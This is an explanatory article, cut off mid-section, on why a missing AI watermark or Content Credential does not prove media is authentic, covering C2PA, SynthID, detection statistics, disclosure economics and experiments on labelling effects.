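# Treating a missing watermark or credential as proof that media is authentic

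## What provenance signals are and why one may be missing

A provenance signal is a visible or machine-readable mark that indicates where a photograph, video, recording or document came from or how it was made. Examples include a logo in the corner of a picture and the date and camera model that a phone writes into an image file. Newer signals are harder to see and to fake. Companies that run AI generators hide marks in the images and audio their systems produce, and some camera makers attach a cryptographic signature at the moment of capture. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and a California law will require camera and phone makers to offer provenance data from 2028, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Microsoft.

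Google and OpenAI each offer a checker for these signals. A user uploads a file, and the software searches it for the signals it can recognise. If it finds none, the result is a negative check. Concluding from a negative check that the item is genuine is called the inference from silence. It can lead to false assurance, meaning more confidence in the item than the check supports. How much a negative check supports depends on which signal is missing and why.

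### Marks on synthetic media, credentials on genuine media

An AI-origin mark, such as the invisible watermark in a ChatGPT image or a platform's "AI-generated" label, identifies an item as generated or altered by AI. An authenticity credential is a signed record, added by a camera or publisher, of who captured or issued an item and any later changes to it.

One technical standard covers both AI-generated media and photographs, which is a common source of confusion. Content Credentials are signed provenance records in an open format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. In a set of answers for publishers, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), the news industry's standards body, notes that OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft embed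 Content Credentials in AI-generated content, that Canon, Sony, Leica and Nikon sell cameras that add them to photographs, and that France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. The presence of Content Credentials therefore does not show whether a file is synthetic, and someone has to read what they record.

### How a signed record works

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its example. When someone takes a picture on a phone that supports the standard, the camera software writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, such as device details and a thumbnail. One assertion, a cryptographic hash, is required. It is a short string computed from the image data, and it changes if even one pixel does. The software lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key, and writes the assertions, claim and signature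 into the JPEG file as a manifest.

Anyone can later check the picture with a validator, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The validator also tests the signature against the matching public key, then looks for the signer's certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List, which the coalition maintains. If all three tests pass, the picture has not changed since a recognised device or program signed it. The tests do not show whether the scene itself was genuine, so a signed photograph of a staged accident would pass. C2PA writes in its explainer that Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data are true, only whether they are well formed, untampered with and from a trusted signer.

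The manifest is hard to forge but easy to lose. It is stored in the file alongside the picture, so any program that copies only the pixels produces a normal-looking photograph with no provenance record.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content itself, carried in an image's pixels, a recording's sound samples, or a text's choice of words. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes Google's SynthID, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, adds a pattern to a finished image, changing it too slightly for people to notice. Another, the decoder, scores any image it receives, and the score tends to be high when the pattern is there.

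Because the decoder's output is a number, somebody has to choose a cut-off. With a low cut-off the checker will flag ordinary photographs; with a high one it will miss marked images. Engineers usually fix the rate of false alarms first and accept whatever misses follow. Gowal and colleagues do this with a calibration set, a collection of *n* images that they know to be unmarked. If *m* of those images score at least as high as the image under test, then

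p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

If none of 999 unmarked calibration images scores as high as the image being checked, p is 1/1000, and declaring a watermark at that level keeps false alarms to one in a thousand unmarked images. The checker also compares the image's score with the scores of marked images, to see how unusual so low a score would be if a watermark were there. If the score would be ordinary in both sets, the checker abstains. A well-built detector has three possible answers: found, not found, and cannot tell.

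The share of watermarks a detector misses at a given cut-off varies greatly by medium. In Google's own tests, at one false alarm in a thousand, the version of SynthID it licenses to partners found 99.72% of image watermarks even after the harshest settings of 30 common edits. Text is much harder to watermark because factual prose allows few alternative wordings in which to hide a pattern. OpenAI reports that, at one false alarm in a hundred, its detector finds the watermark in 69.0% of marked Spanish passages and 42.2% of Romanian ones, the best and worst results among the EU's 24 official languages.

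### How a fingerprint lookup works

A fingerprint is a compact summary of an image that software computes without changing the file and stores in a database next to the image's signed record. It is designed so that a resized or recompressed copy yields nearly the same summary. When a copy turns up without its manifest, the software computes the summary again, searches for the nearest match and retrieves the record. According to *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024), Adobe does this for many millions of images a day from its Firefly generator, and runs another network over each candidate match to reject images that only look similar.

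Gowal and colleagues expect operators to keep fingerprints only for a limited time, because storage costs money and false matches increase as the database grows. An old image's fingerprint may therefore be deleted before anyone checks the image. Collomosse and Parsons point out that if a picture has no metadata and the only tool is a fingerprint, nobody can tell whether the metadata was stripped or was never there.

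Provenance records can be combined with watermarks and fingerprints so that software can recover a record that has been lost from a file. A watermark typically holds only a few hundred bits, too few for a full record but enough for an identifying number. A browser extension can read that number from a picture's watermark and use it to find the repository that holds the record and fetch it. The extension then compares the stored fingerprint with one from the picture on screen, which catches a watermark copied from another image. C2PA calls a record that software can recover this way a durable Content Credential. OpenAI likewise puts both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark into its images so that each can serve as a backup if the other is lost.

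### Five reasons for an empty result

Provenance checks usually find nothing. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count from its web crawls, shows a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images in mid-2026, or 0.22%. A checker may find nothing because nobody attached a mark, ordinary handling destroyed it, someone removed it on purpose, the checker cannot read that maker's marks, or the remaining signal fell below the detection threshold.

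Media may never have had a mark, for many innocent reasons. The camera may lack the feature, or the photographer may have left it off for privacy. AI-generated media may also lack a mark. OpenAI warns that its checker will find nothing in content that predates its signals or that came from an unsupported product, model or export path. People who run an open generator on their own computer don't have to add a mark.

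Ordinary handling does the most damage to signed metadata, and a screenshot or format conversion is enough to remove it. IPTC describes the metadata as removable by design, since many legitimate tools discard it and forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" pin on images that arrive with valid credentials, but the copy it shows to readers no longer contains them, so a reader who saves the image and runs it through a validator will find no credentials.

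Young and colleagues list deliberate removal of provenance signals as one of the main categories of attack in their report. The attacker may want to use an item without restriction or to spread uncertainty about its source. People also remove records for legitimate reasons, and IPTC advises newsrooms to strip every existing credential at publication and sign the item again because the original record could expose a source's location.

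A signal may also seem to be missing because the checker cannot read it. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as the maker's employees can read, from restricted ones, which the maker opens to chosen partners, and public ones, for which anyone can get a decoder. Even tools that use the same watermarking technology may not read each other's marks. ChatGPT images now carry SynthID watermarks, but Google's Gemini app recognises only the SynthID marks of Google's own tools, so a user has to take a ChatGPT image to OpenAI's separate checker, as the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) explains. Content Credentials can also be incompatible with a checker. Gemini supports version 2.2 and later, from products on C2PA's approved list, while Leica and Nikon released cameras that sign photos using older versions.

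Finally, a signal may be present but too faint to detect. A very plain or abstract image has little detail in which to hide a watermark, and a minor AI edit may not carry a detectable one, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. An audio clip can be too short for a watermark to be detected. Heavy compression or cropping can weaken a strong watermark until it falls below the detection threshold, so ordinary handling is often the cause.

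### One photograph, from phone to checker

Suppose a woman photographs storm damage to her roof with a Pixel 10. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), the phone's camera app signs every JPEG it takes with a key that is held in a security chip and used only for that picture. If she uploads the original file to Gemini, she should see a record of its capture, with Google as the signer.

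Someone who read only the main result from OpenAI's checker would think the same intact photograph had no credentials. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the Content Credentials result is `detected` only when OpenAI issued the record and the record includes an AI-generation step. A third-party manifest yields `not_detected`, although other fields in the response may still identify the signer.

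She now sends the picture to her brother on WhatsApp. Sharing an image there normally strips all metadata and compresses the file, whereas sending it as a document keeps the metadata, according to Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide for human rights investigators. Her brother saves the compressed copy and uploads it to Gemini. The photograph never had an AI watermark and no longer has a credential, so Gemini finds neither. Suppose a neighbour makes a fake picture of the same roof with a generator that adds no marks, and sends it by the same route. Gemini gives the same result for that file.

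*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Tencent, defines a signal's durability as the probability that a verifier can still recover it after the processing a file undergoes on its actual route, given that the signal was recoverable beforehand. If WhatsApp strips metadata as the guide describes, the credential embedded in the roof photograph has a durability of zero when she sends the photograph as a picture and close to one when she sends it as a document, though the photograph is equally genuine either way.

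### What people read into the silence

Lynch and Hanna cite research finding that when only synthetic media carry labels, people wrongly assume that unlabelled media are not AI-generated. Google gives this as its reason for having the Pixel sign every photograph. It considers the useful distinction to be between media with verifiable proof of how they were made and media without it.

A missing authenticity credential has the opposite effect, making media seem fake. IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, Canadian and British agencies, says a lack of provenance should not automatically make media less trusted, but predicts that the public may grow suspicious of it anyway once credentials are widespread. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to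 the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then cautions against any assumption based purely on whether an item has them. That caution seems right, because so few images carry a manifest today. The brother with the roof photograph could wrongly judge it real or fake from a single empty result, depending on which signal he had expected to find.

Toolmakers differ in how carefully they describe a negative check. OpenAI tells developers that `not_detected` means only "an absence of detected evidence", and that it neither proves a person made the item nor rules out OpenAI's own generators or anyone else's. Google is less careful on its help page. If the checker finds no SynthID watermark, Google writes, "it means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", though another company's system might have made it. Further down the page, Google acknowledges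 that a watermark may escape detection after many alterations. Google's first statement is a fair guess about a lightly edited file, given how well SynthID survives common edits, but it is too strong for a file from which someone has tried to remove the watermark.

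## The inference from silence, premise by premise

Someone who uploads a file to a checker, sees an empty result and decides that the item is genuine usually makes the step all at once. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Most fakes come from tools that attach an AI-origin mark (coverage).
2. The mark is still present when someone checks the item (survival).
3. The checker in use would find a mark that is present (detection).
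4. The item is a typical case, and nobody made or altered it with the aim of avoiding marks (typicality).
5. An item with no AI mark is authentic (equivalence).

Coverage, survival and detection are rates. Typicality is the assumption that those rates apply to the particular item being checked. Equivalence is about what "authentic" means, so better watermarking cannot make it true.

### How much a negative check is worth

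The likelihood ratio of a finding is the probability of that finding if the item is authentic, divided by its probability if the item is fake. If the ratio is 1, the finding is not evidence either way.

An authentic item gives a negative check unless the checker raises a false alarm. If f is the rate of false alarms on authentic items, the probability of a negative check is 1 − f. A fake gives a positive result when its maker's tool attached a mark, the mark survived and the checker found it. Write c for coverage, s for survival and d for the detection rate. Because s counts only attached marks and d counts only surviving ones, the three multiply to give the probability of a positive result, c·s·d. The probability of a negative check on a fake is therefore 1 − c·s·d, ignoring the rare false alarm on an unmarked fake. Dividing one probability by the other gives:

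likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − c·s·d)

An observer multiplies their odds from before the check by this ratio. The table starts from even odds and uses a value of f near 0. Its inputs are unmeasured values that illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Case | c | s | d | c·s·d | Likelihood ratio | Chance the item is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of fakes get marks, half of marks survive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.29 | 56% |
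| All three rates are high | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 | 7.0 | 88% |
| The faker avoids marking tools or strips the mark | – | – | – | 0.02 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Rates needed for a ratio of 10 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.90 | 10 | 91% |

In the first case, the check raises the probability that the item is authentic only from 50% to 56%. Even when each rate is 95%, one in eight of the items that pass is a fake. A ratio of 10 requires all three rates to be close to 97%, because small losses at each stage compound. A single low rate is also enough to keep the ratio low. If only half of fakes get marks, the ratio is 2 even with perfect survival and detection, which means a 67% chance that the item is authentic.

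A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. With the rates in the first row and one false alarm per thousand authentic items, a checker is 225 times more likely to find a mark in a fake than in an authentic item. In October 2026 a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier circulated on X. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), which was enough to settle where the video came from. If the checker had found nothing, the fact-checkers would still have had almost all their work to do.

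The odds before the check matter as well. Jia and colleagues give an example for detectors that look for traces of synthesis. If 1% of items are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will be right about only 48% of the items it flags. Negative checks, by contrast, look impressive when fakes are rare. If 99% of the pictures in a family chat are genuine, a negative check with a ratio of 1.29 raises the chance that a picture is genuine from 99% to 99.2%. Nearly every picture that passes will be real, and the user may credit the checker for it. If an observer already thinks a video is 80% likely to be fake, the same result raises the chance that it is authentic from 20% to 24%.

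### What the three rates have to describe

Coverage is the share of fakes that carry a mark, so a long list of companies that mark their output does not establish it. The marking duties in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and by then about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code of practice on transparency, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Those companies may produce most of the world's synthetic images and still account for a smaller share of the images that people use to deceive. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that marking is useless unless the vast majority of providers and users adopt it. He doubts that they will, since anyone can run a model on their own machine and some countries may attract AI firms by not requiring marks. "Useless" is too strong for catching careless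 fakes, but it is close to right for treating a missing mark as evidence of authenticity, because a missing mark cannot be more than twice as likely on an authentic image as on a fake until coverage passes one half.

Whether a watermark or credential survives depends on the route the file took, as it did for the roof photograph. An observer who doesn't know that route needs the survival rate for files that arrive as this one did, and can't substitute the rate from a laboratory test of common edits.

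The detection rate d depends on the checker in use and is measured across every maker's marks. Suppose, in the first row of the table, that half of the surviving marks belong to companies whose watermarks this checker cannot read. Then d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the ratio to 1.13, and the chance that the item is authentic to 53%. Running a second company's checker would recover some of that loss. Failed searches should also not be counted as finding nothing. Young and colleagues list "watermark not detectable" and "no access", a validator error, as separate outcomes, and an interface that shows both as "nothing found" has a lower detection rate than its engineers think.

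Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that if a platform sets its threshold for flagging posts too high, casual readers may take unflagged posts as real. A strict threshold for reporting a mark reduces false flags on genuine pictures, but it also misses some marked fakes, which makes every negative result weaker evidence that a picture is real.

### When the faker can choose

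The coverage, survival and detection rates are averages across fakes. Whoever made and shared a particular fake may want it to be taken as authentic, and can choose a generator that adds no marks or strip the mark afterwards. For that fake, c·s·d may be 0.02 even where the average is 0.86.

Observers seldom know which kind of maker they face, but a fake that passes the check is disproportionately likely to come from someone who meant to deceive. Suppose nine in ten fakes come from careless makers, with c·s·d at 0.857, and one in ten from careful makers, with c·s·d at 0.02. The check removes most of the careless fakes and almost none of the careful ones, so careful makers account for 43% of the fakes that pass. The likelihood ratio is 4.4, compared with 7 if every fake came from a careless maker. If half of all fakes come from careful makers, the ratio drops to 1.8, and careful makers account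 for 87% of the fakes that pass.

Economic modelling suggests this kind of selection would arise even among people who don't intend fraud. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to label AI-made content. Each creator can work by hand, use AI and label the result, or use AI and hide it. Viewers value labelled content less, by an amount that varies between audiences, and the platform's detector catches only some of the creators who hide their use of AI. When AI output is moderately valuable, creators work by hand if their audiences dislike AI the most, label their content if their audiences are the most accepting, and hide their use of AI if their audiences fall in between.

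As AI output becomes better and cheaper in the model, all creators come to use it, and they either label it or conceal it. The platform then does best to set no penalty for concealment. Wu and colleagues draw their diagrams for a detector that is right 60% of the time and viewers who take a further fifth off the value of content when they learn that its creator hid the AI. With those values and no penalty, their formulas imply that 77% of creators conceal. The detector misses 40% of them, so about 31% of the platform's content is unlabelled. All of that unlabelled content is AI-made, so anyone who took a missing label as a sign of human work would always be wrong.

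The model covers content made for engagement, so it fits a video channel better than a forged receipt. Forgers have a stronger incentive to conceal their use of AI. A forgery labeled as AI is useless to its maker, and nobody can honestly photograph an event that never happened, so concealment is the only one of the three options that can benefit a forger.

The amount of concealment also depends on how people use the check. Susser and colleagues expect more people to scrub watermarks where a platform uses them for forensics or to ban content than where it only monitors how much synthetic material it hosts. If a bank or an employer starts to accept negative results as proof, fakers have a reason to produce them, and the ratio falls below its level when the policy began.

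### What "authentic" covers

If every generator marked its output, every mark survived and every checker could read them all, a negative check would show that no AI system made or altered the item. But people who ask whether an item is authentic usually want to know whether it is what the person showing it claims, which is a larger question.

A real video or photograph can carry a false caption. Kherraz mentions horrible pictures from one conflict that people reuse to spread fear and hatred in another. Fact-checkers also regularly find real and synthetic material together. For example, Lead Stories' *Video Claiming Florida School Bus Beating Of 'Lily Trejo' By 'Jake Lynch'* (2026) concerns a partly AI-generated video that also used photographs from unrelated cases. A checker given only one of those photographs would presumably find no AI mark. That result would be correct, but it would be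 no evidence that the beating took place.

Conventional editing is a second gap. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) uses "cheapfakes" for media altered by basic splicing or editing, or taken out of context. It cites one of President Joe Biden that a congressman's office created and shared. Basic editing software attaches no AI-origin mark because it uses no AI. Coverage therefore falls if "fake" includes such edits, and it can stay high if "fake" means only "AI-made", but then the conclusion is only that AI did not make the item. The inference from silence often looks stronger than it is because people estimate coverage using the narrow meaning and state their conclusion using the broad one.

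A staged scene is the hardest case because nothing is wrong with the file. A homeowner can pry off a few shingles, photograph the hole with a phone that signs its images, and claim that a storm did the damage. The photo has a valid authenticity credential and no AI watermark, but the claim is still false.

Miscaptioned and staged items pass the check as often as truthful items do, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Their presence also makes the check weaker evidence for every other item. With all three rates at 95%, the ratio falls from 7 to 1.75 if half of the false items in circulation are miscaptioned or staged, and the chance that an unmarked item is what its owner claims falls from 88% to 64%. Jia and colleagues therefore advise verifiers to treat origin, factual truth, attribution and authorization as separate questions, and to ask which of them each piece of evidence bears on.

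Equivalence also fails in the other direction, because a truthful picture can carry an AI mark. Susser and colleagues recall that Meta changed its labelling policy after users complained that it labelled real photographs as synthetic when they had only retouched them with an AI tool. Anyone who counts such photographs as authentic has to raise f. If 10% of authentic pictures carry an AI mark from a minor edit, the first row's ratio falls from 1.29 to 1.16. Against a careful faker, with c·s·d at 0.02, it falls to 0.92. A missing mark is then slight evidence against authenticity, because honest people leave marks in place while the faker removes them.

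### When silence is good evidence

In principle, a negative check can still be evidence of authenticity. If a search would very probably have found something that was there, finding nothing is evidence that there was nothing to find. Whenever a checker finds marks in a larger share of fakes than of authentic items, so that c·s·d exceeds f, a negative check favours authenticity at least a little. Jia and colleagues write of synthesis detectors that failing to find manipulation is not evidence that an item is authentic. That is a sensible warning to users, but too strong as a statement about probability.

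A defender of the inference can go further and argue that people are only drawing it too early. Most people who make synthetic pictures use a popular app and don't try to hide that the pictures are synthetic. If nearly every such app marks its output, the marks survive ordinary sharing, and a single checker reads them all, then an unmarked picture in an ordinary feed is likely to be a photograph. If marking, survival and detection each succeed 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 34, which raises a 50% probability that the picture is a photograph to 97%.

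The argument holds for someone casually wondering whether a stranger's sunset picture is real, or for a platform deciding which of a million uploads to review first. It fails in contested cases, where someone gains if others believe the item. The 99% rates come from people who had no reason to avoid marks, but whoever made a contested item may have had a strong reason to avoid them. Better watermarks do little to fix this, because a forger needs only one generator that doesn't mark its output. Susser and colleagues note that blind spots would remain even if all the major providers marked their output, because of smaller providers and deliberate removal.

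They would rather use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a medium contains, as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease in a town. Weak marks are adequate for that. If a platform knows it finds marks in 22.5% of the synthetic images it hosts, and finds them in 9% of all uploads, it can estimate that about 40% of uploads are synthetic. But it would learn very little about any single image from finding no mark in it.

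### The mirror error

The opposite error is to conclude that an item is fake because it has no authenticity credential. The brother with the roof photograph could have made this error as easily as the inference from silence.

The arithmetic for a missing credential is similar. Let a be the share of authentic items that were given a credential, kept it and reached a checker that could read it, and assume that fakes never carry a valid one. The likelihood ratio of a missing credential is then 1 − a. If authentic photographs carried readable credentials at 0.22%, the rate at which IPTC's crawl found manifests in images generally, a missing credential would lower the probability of authenticity from 50% to 49.9%. At a = 0.95 the probability would fall to 5%, and suspicion would be justified. An observer who finds neither a watermark nor a credential can multiply the two ratios if the two kinds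 of loss are unrelated. If a and c·s·d are both 0.225, the ratios cancel and the probability stays at 50%.

Some proposals would deliberately make missing credentials suspicious. Susser and colleagues observe that anyone can delete signed metadata, so a checker can deter deletion only by treating missing metadata as a reason for doubt, which requires all content, synthetic or not, to carry credentials. Kherraz wants chips in cameras and microphones to sign everything at capture, arguing that governments can regulate a few hardware makers more easily than every AI model. Kherraz concedes that people almost never see an original recording, because someone has usually edited or resized it, which breaks the signature. Unless later software records those edits properly, *a* would stay well below 1 even if every new device had the chip.

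### What economists say about silence

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a version of this problem in which one party holds evidence and chooses whether to show it. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) restates the founding result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that each seller has proof of their product's quality. The seller with the best product shows the proof to avoid being taken for someone with a worse one. The seller with the second-best product is then the best of those still silent, so that seller shows proof too. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, a process known as unravelling, until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by showing proof. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has the worst product.

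The result depends on everyone having evidence they could show. Later models, beginning with Ronald Dye's in 1985 and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon's in 1988, allow that the seller may have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in this work, which is that unravelling fails when observers are unsure how much evidence the other party has and that party cannot prove a lack of it. The owner of an old phone is in this position because they cannot prove that the phone never signed the photograph.

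In a lottery from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a project yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, so it yields 3 on average. Suppose its manager has proof of the result half of the time, and shows a 6 but hides a 0. An observer who sees no proof should expect 2, which is below average but well above the worst result. If the proof instead goes, half of the time, to a rival who wants the project to look bad, and who shows a 0 but hides a 6, an observer who sees no proof should expect 4.

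The two silences correspond to the two errors. An authenticity credential is evidence that an item's owner would like to show, so its absence lowers the odds that the item is authentic, multiplying them by 1 − a. An AI-origin mark resembles evidence held by the rival, because the toolmaker attached it and the faker would prefer that nobody saw it. Finding no mark raises the odds of authenticity, multiplying them by 1/(1 − c·s·d). In both cases, silence is informative only to the extent that evidence would have been available. However, the comparison with the rival makes a missing watermark seem more informative than it is, because the manager in the model cannot prevent the rival from obtaining proof, while a faker can choose a tool that leaves none.

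Ben-Porath and colleagues also show that a generous reading of silence changes what people do. They offer the manager a second project that always yields 4. If observers expect that choice and take silence to mean 4, the manager does better by picking the gamble, hiding a 0 and showing a 6. When the manager has proof at most half of the time, the only equilibrium is for the manager to gamble, and the average result falls from 4 to 3. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a simple disclosure game and found that many who received no information were not sceptical enough about why, at least without repeated feedback. Whether people treat unlabelled pictures the same way would need a separate test.

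### The liar's dividend

The inference from silence and the mirror error are both mistakes about what a check shows. The liar's dividend, a term that Schiff and colleagues credit to the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake because fakes are known to exist, and it doesn't require a check. The Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis, for instance, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos". Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes two ways a society can fail when synthetic media is widespread: credulity, or believing convincing fabrications, and cynicism, or believing nothing, even true evidence. A faker can exploit credulity by pointing to a clean watermark check. The mirror error helps a liar exploit cynicism, because asking why a genuine recording has no credential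 sounds like a technical argument.

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a rebuttal in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or a deepfake. The false claim raised support for the politician more than an apology or no response did when the scandal was reported in writing. It did not consistently lower belief in the scandal, which suggests that some people forgave the politician without being persuaded. The claim mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video, although one type, which rallied supporters against the politician's opponents, worked in one of the two studies that used video. The journal received the paper in April 2022, before the public could generate convincing video from a written prompt, and video evidence may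 have become easier to deny since.

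## Experiments on how people read unlabelled items

The players in Jin, Luca and Martin's disclosure game were not sceptical enough of people who stayed silent. Several research teams have since looked for a similar habit in how people judge pictures online. They usually show one group a mock social media feed in which some of the AI-generated images are labelled, and ask about the posts without labels. A second group rates the same posts in a feed with no labels. If the first group believes those posts more than the second does, researchers call the difference an implied authenticity effect.

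### A test on German Instagram users

The most direct test is *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 877 German Instagram users recruited in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve Instagram-style posts. Six showed real news photographs, and six showed images generated or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, picked at random, carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants said whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

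Both label wordings lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the wordings. People who had seen a label rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.031. That increase is about a fifth the size of the effect on labelled images, or two points on a 100-point scale.

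Most of the rise seems to have come from real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The experiment does not establish that labels made the unlabelled fakes more convincing, but it doesn't rule that out, because the difference between the two increases was not significant either. The researchers planned their sample to detect effects of 15 points, far larger than this one. Participants were wary of the fakes even when no images were labelled, rating the six AI images about 0.27 on average and the six real photographs about 0.63.

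The researchers had predicted that "Misleading" would raise belief in unlabelled images more than "AI-generated" would. But they pooled the two groups in their spillover analysis, and they report a comparison of the wordings only for labelled images.

Believing unlabelled posts more can be reasonable. Half the posts were fake and half of those fakes carried labels, so an unlabelled post had a two-in-three chance of being genuine, up from one in two. A participant who knew those proportions, and had not yet looked at the picture, should have raised their belief by 17 points. Participants were not told the proportions, and their belief rose by two points. The experiment is evidence that people treat a missing label as a sign of authenticity, though in this feed they did so less than the proportions would have justified.

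The figures also allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more harm than good. A label lowers belief in a fake by about 0.09, while belief in an unlabelled fake rises by at most about 0.019. Average belief in fakes therefore falls once labels cover more than about 17% of them, provided that the effect on unlabelled fakes is the same at every level of coverage. But that average counts every fake equally, and a small rise in belief in a deliberate deception may matter more than a large fall in belief in a joke picture.

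The 877 participants had an average age of 31, only four were 65 or over, and they rated their internet skills at 4.3 out of 5. Pawelczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that their two kinds of image were not cleanly separate. One of the "AI" images was a real photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg with the words on her sign changed, which anyone could do with ordinary editing software.

### The older idea behind it

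The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false headlines carry warnings, readers judge the headlines without warnings to be more accurate, perhaps because they assume fact-checkers have approved them. They called this the implied truth effect. On the 0-to-1 scale that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, warnings in the first experiment lowered belief by 0.032 and raised belief in unmarked headlines by 0.011. In the second experiment, larger warnings strengthened both effects, and the rise remained about one-third the size of the drop. Adding "Verified" labels removed the implied truth effect, because readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant.

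Researchers soon asked whether AI labels would do the same. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the possibility of an "implied un-manipulated effect". *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) suggested that an implied authenticity effect might arise, but its experiment could not test for one because the 7,579 American participants saw only misleading AI images. Every label tested reduced belief, with "AI-generated" lowering it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27.

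The analogy is imperfect because a fact-check warning concerns whether a claim is true, while an AI label concerns only how someone made an image. A reader who assumes that unmarked headlines have passed a check is at least right that the check concerns truth.

### A larger sample and a near-zero result

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a total of 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. As in Germany, people who saw a partly labelled set judged the unlabelled content to be more authentic. This result, from more than twelve times as many participants, makes it less likely that the German finding was a fluke. Labels also reduced people's belief in posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

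Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found a much smaller effect. In their follow-on study, people who had seen labelled synthetic images were hardly more likely than others to think that a person had made the unlabelled synthetic images that came next. They attribute the near-zero result to labels having two opposite effects, implying that unlabelled images were authentic but also making people more sceptical of everything they saw afterwards.

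This conflicts with the German result less than it seems. Sanderson and colleagues found no significant effect for unlabelled fakes, and the German study found no significant rise for them either. A label can make unmarked pictures look more trustworthy by teaching readers that the platform marks fakes, but it can also make every picture look less trustworthy by reminding them that the feed contains fakes. If both happen, the net effect could go either way on another platform.

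### When people take a missing label as support for a claim

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in April 2025, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Each person judged 24 mock posts, twelve with human-made images, mostly photographs, and twelve with AI images. Half of the claims in each dozen were true, so an image's origin did not indicate whether the claim beside it was true. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. In the last group, one in three AI images had no label and one in three human-made images wrongly had one. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

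In this design, half of the labelled posts and half of the unlabelled posts were true, so a missing label had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no information about whether a claim was true. Someone who understood what the labels meant would have ignored them when judging the claims.

Participants responded to the labels. They rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it had none. Compared with the control group, the groups that saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with human-made images. Human-made images never carried a label in the second group and seldom did in the third. The paper's fitted model implies that a typical participant in the control group rejected a typical false claim with a human-made image about 72% of the time, and that the rate was about three percentage points lower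 in the groups with labels. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not change significantly.

Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises with skill:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

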